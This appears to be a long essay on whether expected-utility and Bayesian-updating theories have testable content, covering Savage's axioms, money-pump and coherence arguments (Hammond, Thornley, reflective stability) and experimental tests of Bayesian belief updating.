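The expected loss is 0, and no other policy does better under this prior. Tossing a coin and declining the ticket still loses 0.5 on average, but it no longer dominates the agent's policy, which does better when Monday's forecast is wrong and Tuesday's is right.

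The same trick works for any number of days. Suppose each decision depends only on its own day's weather and forecast, and the total loss is the sum of the daily losses. If each day's policy is optimal under some full-support prior for that day, then the product of these priors also has full support, and the daily policies are jointly optimal under it.

Experience may not correct such a prior. If the agent treats mornings as independent of one another, with unreliable forecasts on umbrella mornings and reliable ones on betting mornings, no run of results will change what it expects the next day, even though it obeys Bayes' theorem throughout. We could expose this odd belief by offering the agent a choice between a ticket on Monday's forecast and one on Tuesday's. It would choose Tuesday's, but that wouldn't show that it had broken any of Savage's axioms.

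Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally. Somebody can follow that principle by treating everyone equally badly. Similarly, Savage's axioms require an agent's beliefs to fit together, but not to fit the evidence. Their earlier paper *Rationality of Belief* (2004) describes a graduate student who may satisfy all the axioms while being certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' theorem and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to recognise his talent.

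### Options that nobody can choose

In the ticket example, the contradiction disappeared when we described the worlds in more detail. One could try to prevent this by describing everything that might matter from the start, so that nobody can add anything later. Gilboa and his co-authors say economists usually interpret Savage this way. A state then "resolves all uncertainty", including what each of the agent's actions would lead to.

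The number of acts grows quickly under this approach. Suppose the agent can take the umbrella or leave it, and will end up either comfortable or uncomfortable. A state has to specify the result of both actions, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. An act in Savage's sense assigns one of the two outcomes to each of the four states, which gives 2⁴ = 16 conceivable acts. The agent can carry out only two of them. It must compare the two acts in each of the 120 possible pairs, although it will face only one of these choices. With three actions and three outcomes, there are 27 states and 3²⁷ acts, or about 7.6 trillion.

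Many of these acts are impossible to carry out. One of the 16 makes the agent comfortable exactly when the umbrella would have made no difference. To arrange this, somebody would need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

Gilboa and colleagues use a two-urn version of the Ellsberg paradox to show how such acts can matter. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 in an unknown mix. Suppose somebody would rather bet on either colour from the known urn than on either colour from the unknown one. To show that this preference violates the sure-thing principle, we need states that specify the colour of the ball drawn from each urn.

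The bets "black from the known urn" and "red from the unknown urn" both win if the known urn yields black and the unknown urn yields red, and both lose if the colours are the other way round. According to the sure-thing principle, swapping these shared results shouldn't change the person's preference. But the swap turns the first bet into "black from the unknown urn" and the second into "red from the known urn". The person still prefers the known urn, so their preference switches from the first bet to the second.

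The argument is valid, but it depends on whether the two balls would have had different colours, which the person will never find out because they draw from only one urn. Gilboa and his co-authors think that somebody who understands this might still reasonably prefer breaking the principle to inventing a probability.

Gilboa and colleagues also doubt that anyone could test the axioms in most real decisions. Suppose we see Mary leave her job for another one. We could describe her choice with states that specify only her future salary, or also her chances of promotion, or also how promotion would depend on her effort. Each description adds choices we haven't seen her make. Calling Mary rational then means that her behaviour satisfies Savage's axioms under *some* description, a claim they call "quite weak, and perhaps vacuous".

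An all-inclusive description also makes it hard to choose a prior. Any information that might help must be part of the states, so the agent has to choose its prior as if it didn't yet have that information.

Savage did not intend the theory to cover every source of uncertainty. He did describe an act as a strategy that a person adopts once and for all before birth, but Gilboa and his co-authors read this as partly a caricature of his own argument. He also wrote about "small worlds", simplified descriptions for a particular decision. The umbrella and the ticket contradict each other in a small world with one forecast, but they need not in a slightly larger one that records two days. The axioms don't settle which small world to use. Binmore (2017) raises a similar concern when he compares Savage's axioms with Euclid's and asks why axioms that work well in one environment should hold in every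 other.

### Money pumps

*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out, in two steps, the usual argument against giving up any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, its preferences violate the axioms. And if they violate the axioms, some sequence of choices will leave the agent worse off than it could have been.

The simplest case is the money pump for circular preferences. In Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an agent with such preferences among cities wastes time on taxi rides.

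Yudkowsky says this argument doesn't determine which city the agent should prefer. Three pizza toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings avoids paying to go in circles. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose a favourite from each of the three pairs of toppings, so the argument excludes only two.

Requiring choices to fit a single ranking excludes far more patterns when there are more options. Ten pizza toppings make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose one topping from each pair. Only about 3.6 million of these fit a ranking, roughly one in ten million. This assumes that a mushroom pizza counts as the same option in every choice. If it counts as a different option whenever the alternative is different, every pattern fits a ranking again.

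### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988. He aimed to derive Bayesian rationality, his term in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* for assigning probabilities to uncertain events, maximising expected utility and revising those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a summary of the argument that Hammond endorsed.

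Hammond considers *decision trees*, diagrams that branch whenever the agent makes a choice or learns something. A rule specifies which options are acceptable at every choice in every tree, and it always accepts at least one. He begins with three premises:

- *Consequentialism*: if two trees make the same consequences available, the rule leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
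- *Consistency*: the rule treats the remaining part of a tree as it would treat that part if it were a whole tree.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every possible finite tree with the consequences in question.

The Allais paradox shows how these premises lead to the independence axiom. Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of getting to choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of £5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The other 89% of the time, it receives a fixed prize. If the fixed prize is £1 million, the agent is choosing between a certain £1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the fixed prize is nothing, it is choosing between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million.

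Consistency requires the agent to choose the same way whatever the fixed prize would have been. Consequentialism implies that the agent's choice doesn't depend on whether it chooses before or after learning that it won't receive the fixed prize. So an agent that prefers the certain million must also prefer the 11% chance of a million, and the common pattern of choices violates one of the premises.

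If small changes in the probabilities also never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. To derive a prior as well, Hammond also requires that the agent's choice not depend on the state when the state doesn't affect what the agent receives. He also needs the same consequences to be available in every state, and at least three consequences that the agent ranks differently.

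This last condition excludes an agent that is indifferent between everything. The unrestricted domain excludes the other trivial case, where the utilities reward whatever the agent does. If regret over a lost million is part of a consequence, for example, the domain must also include trees where the agent feels that regret without having had the chance of a million. If the consequence includes the whole history of choices, it fits only one tree, and the domain can't be unrestricted. So Hammond's argument has content only if the consequences leave out most of the history.

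Consistency is also open to dispute. Suppose a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Once the coin has picked a child, consistency requires her to treat the remaining choice as a new problem, so she should toss again. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that preferences like hers either depend on something irrelevant to her own values or are not forward-looking. One response he considers is to redescribe the outcomes, so that a treat given after a fair toss is different from a treat given without a toss.

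A comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* objects more broadly that an agent following the usual arguments stops caring about the worlds where it would have observed something else. The commenter thinks a reflectively stable agent, roughly one that would choose to keep its present way of deciding, would still care about them.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Coherence arguments rest on the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. People in AI safety often cite theorems for this claim, but Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of them proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominance, but it assumes that the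 agent can already compare any two results.

Thornley's main target is Completeness. An agent may lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap* between the two.

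Anyone with such a gap seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the agent can take the egg and a dollar, or go on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without a dollar added to the egg. So it might go on and then take the egg, giving up a dollar for nothing.

But the agent doesn't have to do this. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent takes the album after passing up the egg and the dollar.

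If the agent knows the whole tree in advance and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against them. The agent wouldn't have gone on if everything ahead were worse than something it was giving up, so the policy always leaves at least one option. If the policy rules out an option for being worse than one the agent gave up, then by transitivity it also rules out anything worse than that option, so it can't push the agent from a better option to a worse one.

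The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for Completeness and the other three axioms, but Thornley notes that the arguments for the other three assume Completeness. If the argument for Completeness fails, the other arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

The policy does violate Hammond's consistency, because the agent's second choice depends on what it has already turned down. Someone who accepts consistency would say that the egg and the dollar are no longer available, so they shouldn't matter. Thornley can reply that the agent loses nothing by remembering them, while an agent with gaps that forgets them may lose a dollar. This is a good reply if the question is what a capable agent might do, as it is for Thornley.

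Thornley's objection and the triviality problem are compatible. In this tree, passing up the egg and the dollar to take the album fits a utility function that ranks the album highest. Choices can conflict with a single utility function only when we compare trees. The agent might take the album over the egg and a dollar in one tree, and the plain egg over the album in another. A utility function that fit both choices would have to rank the plain egg at least as high as the album, and the album at least as high as the egg and a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. So Thornley's agent can avoid waste in every tree even though no single utility function fits what it would do in all of them.

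### Values only at the end

johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, tries to show that coherence can rule something out without any trades or adversaries. An agent moves between states in a fully predictable world until a final time. Only the final state has a value, and nothing that happens on the way earns a reward.

Suppose an agent can move to any of three rooms or stay put at every step, and its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in the first room, the policy is optimal only if that room is at least as good as the other two. The same holds for the second and third rooms, so the policy is optimal from every starting room only if all three have the same value, in which case the agent has nothing to gain or lose by moving.

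According to the theorem, this happens exactly when the policy's choices force all the final states to have the same value. If the agent could have reached either of two states, and sometimes ends in one and sometimes in the other, the two must have the same value. If a chain of such ties links all the states, they must all have the same value.

With one move left, there are 3³ = 27 policies for the three rooms. The theorem excludes the six that lead from the three rooms to three different rooms. Each of the other 21 fits some assignment of values to the rooms that aren't all the same. If we also forbid ties between any two rooms, only three policies remain, each of which leads to a single room from all three.

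The theorem excludes two trivial cases by assumption: constant values and rewards before the end. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* calls the second restriction essential, because rewards along the way would allow Shah's construction.

We also need to know what the agent would do from different starting rooms. If we only see it stay in the first room, we can explain this by giving that room the highest value. As in the ticket example, the claim that the agent maximises expected utility gets its content from requiring one set of values to cover several situations.

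A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why we should expect a superintelligent system to have utilities of this restricted kind. The theorem assumes the restriction, so it gives no reason to expect it. It doesn't derive a prior either, because the agent always knows which state it is in and what each action will do. The post acknowledges that the proof would fail if the agent were uncertain about its current state.

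The theorem also doesn't show that Thornley's agent wastes anything. If the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album are the only final states, the agent's choices across different trees may force all three to have the same value, even though its policy stops it from giving up the dollar for nothing. The post argues that coherence concerns the preferences that choices reveal, whatever else we might mean by "preference". But the agent in the theorem has no memory apart from the current state, so it can't follow Thornley's policy unless the state records what it has turned down.

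### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* considers agents that choose from numbered lists of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, without assuming that the agents have preferences. An agent is a *consequentialist* in the paper's sense if the list alone determines how it chooses. An agent that always picks the first item qualifies, as does one that picks at random.

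The agent must also be *reflectively stable*. Suppose it has to choose a successor, who will then face one of several lists with known probabilities. If some candidate would produce the same results as the agent on every list, the agent's choice must lead to those results overall. *Reflective stability* gives an example of an agent that fails a similar test. A satisficer, which accepts anything good enough, would approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it might also approve of a maximiser, whose results would be good enough too.

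For example, an agent that always picks the first item on a list might have to choose a successor, which will then choose between an umbrella and a raincoat. The successor's list is equally likely to start with either. A successor like the agent would therefore get each half the time, while another candidate would always take the umbrella. If the candidates come in this order, the agent's own list is "an even chance of either" followed by "an umbrella for certain". To be stable, the agent must pick the first option, the successor like itself.

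Now suppose we replace the raincoat-first list with one where every option is an umbrella. A successor like the agent would now get an umbrella for certain. Another candidate would take the raincoat when it could, and so get each item half the time. If this candidate comes first, the agent again faces a list with an even chance of a raincoat or an umbrella first and an umbrella for certain second, but this time it must pick the second. A consequentialist has to make the same choice from identical lists, so the agent can't be stable.

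The proof extends this argument to all lotteries. If an agent could move in one direction from its choice on one list, and in exactly the opposite direction from its choice on another, we can build the same kind of contradiction. The directions it declines therefore all lie on one side of a line, or of a hyperplane when there are more outcomes. As in the complete class theorem, the numbers come from a separating hyperplane, but here they are utilities instead of probabilities.

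Constant utilities are impossible because they would give the agent no direction to favour. If two lotteries tie on the main utility, the agent must break the tie with a second utility, then a third if they still tie, and so on. The post counts this as expected-utility maximisation, although such an agent can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity axiom.

The requirement that every list of lotteries over the outcomes be possible also rules out utilities that reward the agent for its own actions. If "the agent took the umbrella" were part of an outcome, then in some list, leaving the umbrella at home would be certain to lead to that outcome, which is impossible. So each outcome must be something that any action could in principle bring about.

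The post admits that people choose their successors no more often than they meet money pumps. It expresses the hope that a similar theorem might apply to thinking, since forming a plan resembles choosing the agent that will carry it out. But thinking can also improve our predictions, while the theorem assumes that the choice of successor doesn't affect the probabilities.

Those probabilities come with the lists, so the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent believes. An agent that reverses forecasts because it thinks they are usually wrong can be reflectively stable, and it would choose a successor that reverses them too.

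## Can an experiment show that someone is not a Bayesian maximiser?

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on whether people update by Bayes' theorem and maximise expected utility, and they face the same difficulty we had with the agent that reverses forecasts. Suppose an experimenter tells a subject that rain and dry weather are equally likely and that a forecast is right 80% of the time. After a forecast of rain, Bayes' theorem gives an 80% probability of rain, but the subject reports 60%. The subject may have underreacted to the forecast, or may have updated correctly but doubted the experimenter and thought the forecast was right only 60% of the time.

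### What the subject thinks is going on

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that an experiment of this kind tests both the theory and the experimenter's assumptions about how the subjects understand the experiment. They show that if we put no limits on that understanding, "anything goes". Any behaviour is then consistent with standard updating, even if it looks like overconfidence or a stubborn attachment to old beliefs. Leaving the subjects' understanding open has the same effect as allowing a free choice of prior over pairs of worlds and observations.

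Shmaya and Yariv also show that updating has testable implications when the protocol restricts what subjects can believe about the experiment. They suggest that generating the information during the experiment may achieve this. For example, a subject who watches the experimenter draw balls from an urn has less reason to be suspicious than one who is given a list of earlier draws, which somebody might have selected.

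The Monty Hall problem shows that the best choice can depend on such suspicions. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door, which is empty, and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Most people stay with their first choice, and textbooks treat this as an error because switching wins two times in three. That figure assumes that the host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door. If the host opened one of the other doors at random and it was empty, switching and staying are equally good. If the host makes the offer only to contestants who have picked the prize, staying always wins.

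*Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence of cognitive bias* (2018), which considers similar situations, argues that the force of Bayesian decision theory comes from the relationship between choices made before and after the evidence, and not solely from comparing choices made after different pieces of evidence. In the umbrella problem, we saw only what the agent did after each forecast, so we could always find beliefs to fit. If we also know what the agent believed beforehand, we can compare the fitted beliefs with those earlier ones. How much this helps depends on what we may assume about the signals.

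### A signal that never arrives

In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) imagines an experimenter with far better data than any real one has. The experimenter sees people's beliefs directly, instead of inferring them from choices, and observes a population so large that there is no sampling error. Everyone starts with the same beliefs and receives signals from the same source. The only thing the experimenter doesn't know is what these people expected the signals to be like.

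In Molavi's example there are two states, which we can call Rain and Dry. Everyone starts by giving rain a probability of 0.5. Later, a quarter of them give it 0.8 and the rest are certain of it, so everyone's probability of rain has risen. This looks impossible for Bayesians, because a person who knows that any news will raise their probability of rain should have raised it already.

The way out is a third signal that people expected but that nobody received. The table shows beliefs that fit the data.

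| | Signal that leads to 0.8 | Signal that leads to certainty | Signal that nobody receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this signal and Rain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability of this signal and Dry | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, so the table matches the initial beliefs. After the first signal, the probability of rain is 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8, and after the second it is 1, as observed. These people thought there was a 44% chance of a signal that would prove the weather to be dry. They were wrong about that, but they followed Bayes' theorem exactly.

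With finitely many states, this construction can fit any later beliefs, as long as people still give zero probability to every state they gave zero probability at first. (Even this restriction may not hold if they receive a signal they thought impossible, since Bayes' theorem then doesn't apply.) If their prior gave every state positive probability, *any* later pattern of beliefs fits.

*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi 2025) contains the latest version of the result. It defines a "misspecified Bayesian" as somebody who applies Bayes' theorem to a possibly wrong model of the signals. A sequence of beliefs could belong to such a person if the prior is a mixture of the average later belief and some other distribution. In the example, the average later probability of rain is 0.95, and 0.5 is a mixture of 0.95 and 0 with weights of 10/19 and 9/19. The theory does rule out some beliefs when the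 unknown quantity has no upper limit, such as the cost of a flood. In that case, later beliefs can't have heavier tails than the prior, meaning that they can't make extreme values more likely by a factor that grows without bound. Molavi concludes that testing Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many environments.

### What each assumption rules out

The tests that work add assumptions about what subjects believe about the signals. The table shows how much each one strengthens the test for a subject who starts by giving rain a probability of 0.5. Each column shows a possible pair of later beliefs, the first after a forecast of "rain" and the second after "dry".

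| What we assume the subject knows | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the forecasts | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| "Rain" and "dry" are the only possible forecasts | fails | fits | fits | fits |
| They are also equally common | fails | fails | fits | fits |
| Each is also right 80% of the time | fails | fails | fails | fits |

The second row is the condition that Shmaya and Yariv use, as Molavi describes it. If the subject knows which signals are possible, the prior must be a weighted average of the beliefs that follow those signals. No weighted average of 0.9 and 0.7 is 0.5, so the first subject can't be a Bayesian. The second subject can be one if they expect a forecast of "rain" 20% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

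In the third row, the subject must also be right about how often each signal occurs. The average of the later beliefs, weighted by these true frequencies, must then equal the prior. Economists call this the *martingale property*, and many tests of Bayesian updating use it. The second subject fails because 0.9 and 0.4 average 0.65. The third subject, who reverses the forecast, still passes. The reversal is ruled out only in the last row, which assumes that the subject knows how reliable the forecast is.

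Molavi thinks the stronger assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the signals and can explain how they work. But there is evidence that subjects do not always accept the explanation. Bland and Rosokha (2021) studied how people learn about an uncertain process, both when the experimenter described it as a lottery over lotteries and when the experimenter left the odds vague. They estimated that most subjects learned by Bayes' rule, but found strong evidence against the common assumption that people's initial beliefs agree with what the experimenter has told them. A researcher who relied on that assumption could mistake these subjects' unusual priors for errors in updating.

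An experimenter can also ask people what they expect. If the third subject says that forecasts are right 80% of the time and then gives rain a probability of 0.2 after a forecast of "rain", the two answers contradict each other. Molavi shows that the theory makes sharp predictions if we can ask people about everything in their model of the world, including the signals. Bohren and Hauser (2023), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, give the exact conditions under which some wrong model of the world accounts for both a person's way of updating and the person's forecast of their own future beliefs. When such a model exists, it is unique, so an experimenter who asks for these forecasts has much less freedom to invent a model afterwards. This method relies on people being able to say what they expect, because their behaviour alone doesn't show it.

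### Sequences of actions

Sometimes we see what people do but not what they have learned. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, ask which sequences of actions could come from a Bayesian whose utility function we know but whose prior and information we don't. They assume that the agent's actions don't affect what information arrives.

In their first example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if the executive completes both rounds and conditions are good.

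| | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests and then pulls back may be competent, even though not investing would have been better whatever the conditions. The executive may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second. The executive could have avoided the wasted investment only by staying out at the start, which would also have meant losing the chance to invest twice and gain 2. To be fair, critics have to recommend a change that the executive could have made without knowing the future.

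de Oliveira and Lamba call a rule for changing one's actions a *deviation rule*, and allow it to depend only on what has happened so far. A sequence of actions is *truly dominated* if some deviation rule makes it strictly better in every state without making any other sequence worse. Their theorem is that no prior and no information can justify a sequence of actions if and only if the sequence is truly dominated. If there is only one decision to make, this reduces to Pearce's lemma, which we applied to each forecast separately.

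The second example shows what the theorem excludes. A firm can adopt technology X or Y now, or wait and adopt one later. The right technology is worth 5 and the wrong one 3, and waiting multiplies these values by a factor δ below 1. A firm that chooses now by tossing a coin gets 4 on average, whichever technology is right. A firm that waits gets at most 5δ. So if δ is below 0.8, tossing a coin beats waiting, whatever the firm could learn in the meantime. If δ is 0.8 or more, a firm that thinks the technologies equally promising and expects to learn which is right may reasonably wait.

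With data on many firms, the share that pull back matters too. In the investment example, any single executive might have a good reason to pull back, but at most two-thirds of them can have one. Suppose two-thirds pull back and lose 1 each, and the rest invest twice under good conditions and gain 2 each. The average gain is then 0, the same as from never investing. If more than two-thirds pull back, the average is negative even if all the others gain 2, and firms with these payoffs would have done better to stay out.

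These conclusions depend on knowing the payoffs. An executive who enjoys starting projects could rationally pull back every time. De Oliveira and Lamba also show that the more risk-averse an agent is, the harder it is to rule out a sequence of actions. We can also use the theorem to infer preferences. If we assume that a firm is rational and see it wait, we can conclude that its δ is at least 0.8 without knowing anything about its information.

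### How much beliefs should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only a record of how a person's probability π for an event changes over time. The person's *uncertainty* is π(1 − π), which is highest when π is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the person is sure. The *movement* is the sum of the squared changes in π. For a Bayesian with correct beliefs about the signals, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the signals are.

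Suppose a subject's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 after a forecast. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. This agreement is not evidence that the subject is Bayesian, because the two quantities are equal for *any* change that starts at 0.5. A person who always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would not be a Bayesian with correct beliefs, but would pass this test. The next step, when a subject at 0.8 sees the weather, is more informative. If the belief was right, it moves by 0.2 four times in five and by 0.8 one time in five, so the average movement is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.16 to 0.

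The agent that thinks forecasts are usually wrong gives rain a probability of 0.2 after a forecast of "rain", but rain then follows four times in five. The agent's average movement at this step is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52, more than three times the fall in uncertainty. It fails the test, although it has applied Bayes' theorem correctly throughout.

Augenblick and Rabin assume that the person's initial probability matches the objective one and that later beliefs follow from the true process behind the signals. They note that the test can't reject someone whose beliefs would be appropriate for some other process, but that adding the final outcome to the record exposes many such people. That is why our agent passes until we add the weather to the record. Someone who overlooks a piece of evidence also passes, because their beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never received it.

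A single person's record can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer. If they are Bayesian, their expected movement, the sum of squared changes in their belief, is 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so the probability that it exceeds 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin lower the threshold from 5 to 2.69 by also bounding the variance. Eight swings between 20% and 80% would exceed it. There is no corresponding threshold for too little movement, because a Bayesian may well approach certainty in tiny steps. For example, if any gaffe would lose a politician the election, each day without one makes a win slightly more likely.

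Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable trait. Random reporting errors also increase measured movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to produce the whole excess. An algorithm that predicted baseball games showed slightly too little movement. In sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

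Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found a much larger gap. Average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. People also changed their expectations more after offers that were higher than expected. Brown and Chan call this strong evidence of non-Bayesian learning. By Molavi's argument, Bayesians who thought each wage offer was far more informative than it was would produce the same results. In either case, these people expected their beliefs to change less than they did, or didn't think about it.

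Some researchers test for correct beliefs directly. An agent has *rational expectations* if its forecasts are right on average, given what it knows. Each outcome is then the forecast plus an error the agent couldn't have predicted, so outcomes have the same average as forecasts but are more spread out. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2021), in *Rationalizing rational expectations*, turn this into a test that works even when forecasts and outcomes come from separate surveys whose respondents can't be matched. An agent that reverses weather forecasts could pass if the surveys record only how often it expects rain and how often rain falls, because the mistake shows up only when its expectations are compared with the weather day by day.

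Laboratory results are mixed. Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, found that people in a financial task updated close to the Bayesian benchmark on average, and didn't tend to give good news more weight than bad. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a tightly controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A defender of Bayes could explain this pattern by saying that people don't quite believe what they are told about a signal's reliability, and so treat every signal as moderately informative. But the defender would then have to explain why people also do this in markets, where they have had time to learn how informative the news is.

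### Choices with known odds

Tests of expected utility can avoid much of this trouble by fixing the probabilities and the payoffs. In a typical experiment, a subject divides a budget many times, at different prices, between assets that pay off in different states. Suppose the experimenter draws a red or a black ball, each with probability 1/2. A red ticket pays £1 if the ball is red, and a black ticket pays £1 if it is black.

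Whether a choice is a mistake for somebody who prefers more money can depend on what they believe. Suppose black tickets cost £2 and red ones cost £1, and a subject spends £12 on two red and five black. If the subject thinks the colours are equally likely, this is a mistake, because five red and two black would give the same chances of winning £5 or £2 for only £9. But the extra black tickets may be worth the money if the subject thinks black is more likely.

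Other violations appear only when we compare several choices. When the subject splits the budget optimally, the last pound spent on each colour adds the same expected utility. So if red tickets cost twice as much as black ones and the colours are equally likely, an extra pound of winnings must be worth twice as much to the subject when red comes up. Let u′(x) be the value of an extra pound to a subject who has won x pounds, and suppose it changes smoothly with x.

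| Price of red relative to black | Red tickets bought | Black tickets bought | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | u′(4) = 2 × u′(8) |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | u′(2) = 2 × u′(4) |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | u′(2) = 3 × u′(8) |

The first two rows imply that u′(2) is four times u′(8), and the third implies that it is three times u′(8). No smooth utility function fits all three choices unless we may also choose the prior. A probability of 4/7 for red removes the contradiction, because the ratios in the last column become 1.5, 1.5 and 2.25, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter can swap the prices of the two colours. If the subject then makes the mirror-image choices, those choices require a probability of 3/7 for red, so no single prior fits all six choices.

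*Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) develops a general method for checking data of this kind without assuming a particular formula for the utility function. The method can allow subjects to like risk or require that they dislike it. It also gives an index of how badly a subject fails, which is roughly how far we would have to shrink the subject's budgets before the choices fit. The paper applies the method to several portfolio experiments and compares expected utility with rival theories, including one in which people dislike disappointment and one in which they distort the probabilities.

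The share of subjects who pass isn't enough for such a comparison, because more people will fit a more permissive theory. In an earlier version of the paper, Polisson and colleagues also report each model's power (its ability to reject random choices) and its predictive success. The usual measure of predictive success, from the economist Reinhard Selten, is the share of subjects who fit the theory minus the share of all possible behaviour that the theory allows. This measure quantifies the triviality problem. When the prior is over pairs of weather and forecast, the theory allows all four umbrella policies, so everybody fits and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. For the forecast dial with ten readings and known likelihoods, it allows only 11 of the 1,024 policies. If 90% of people followed one of those 11, the score would be about 0.89.

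Most earlier experiments looked for violations of one axiom, usually Independence, the axiom at stake in the Allais paradox. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2021) tests all the axioms together, one subject at a time. This matters because somebody who violates Independence may also choose inconsistently in more basic ways. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure when some of the odds are unknown. It measures how far each subject falls short of a weaker standard, which allows a person to hold several priors and requires only that they avoid dominated choices. It then measures how much further the subject falls short of expected utility. The two gaps differed significantly in size for 140 of the 154 subjects.

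Even when an experiment states the odds, a defender can still argue that a participant is a Bayesian maximiser. Grant, Kline and colleagues point out in *A theory of robust experiments for choice under uncertainty* that participants' own probabilities may differ slightly from the stated ones, and that experimenters find this hard to check. Such a difference could explain a narrow failure, but it can't easily explain why somebody buys the wrong colour at every price, since no small change in the odds would make those choices optimal.

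### Bayesian models of the mind

In *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) describe Bayesian models as ubiquitous in economics, psychology and neuroscience, and ask whether they suit the choices they are meant to explain. In neuroscience, Karl Friston and others cite the complete class theorem as a reason to treat any behaviour, including the symptoms of an illness, as optimal under some prior. The task is then to find out which prior the person has.

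In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that Bayesian modellers can alter the priors, likelihoods and utilities to fit whatever data they get, which makes the models unfalsifiable. They added that Bayesian theories rarely predict the data better than simpler alternatives. Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why people build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the approach with specific rivals.

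The theorems about data support Bowers and Davis when a modeller chooses the prior, the likelihoods and the utilities to fit a single experiment, but they don't settle the matter when the same prior has to fit several. For example, people tend to see a faint pattern as moving more slowly than a bold one at the same speed. A Bayesian explanation is that the brain expects things to move slowly and relies more on this expectation when the visual evidence is poor. If we estimate the expectation from judgements about faint patterns, we can use it to predict judgements about patterns that are blurred or visible only briefly, and those predictions may fail. Friston's approach to illness can be tested in the same way. We should be able to use a prior inferred from a patient's choices in one task to predict what the patient does in another. If each task needs a new prior, the model hasn't explained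 the patient's choices in any of them.

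## Does it help to allow only realistic or simple priors?

An agent that accepts the complete class theorem has a reason to replace any dominated policy, but it still has to choose among the undominated ones. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the theorem doesn't help with this choice. In the essay's terms, the theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian. Some local optima are poor, and a policy that falls slightly short of a much better optimum can do better than they do.

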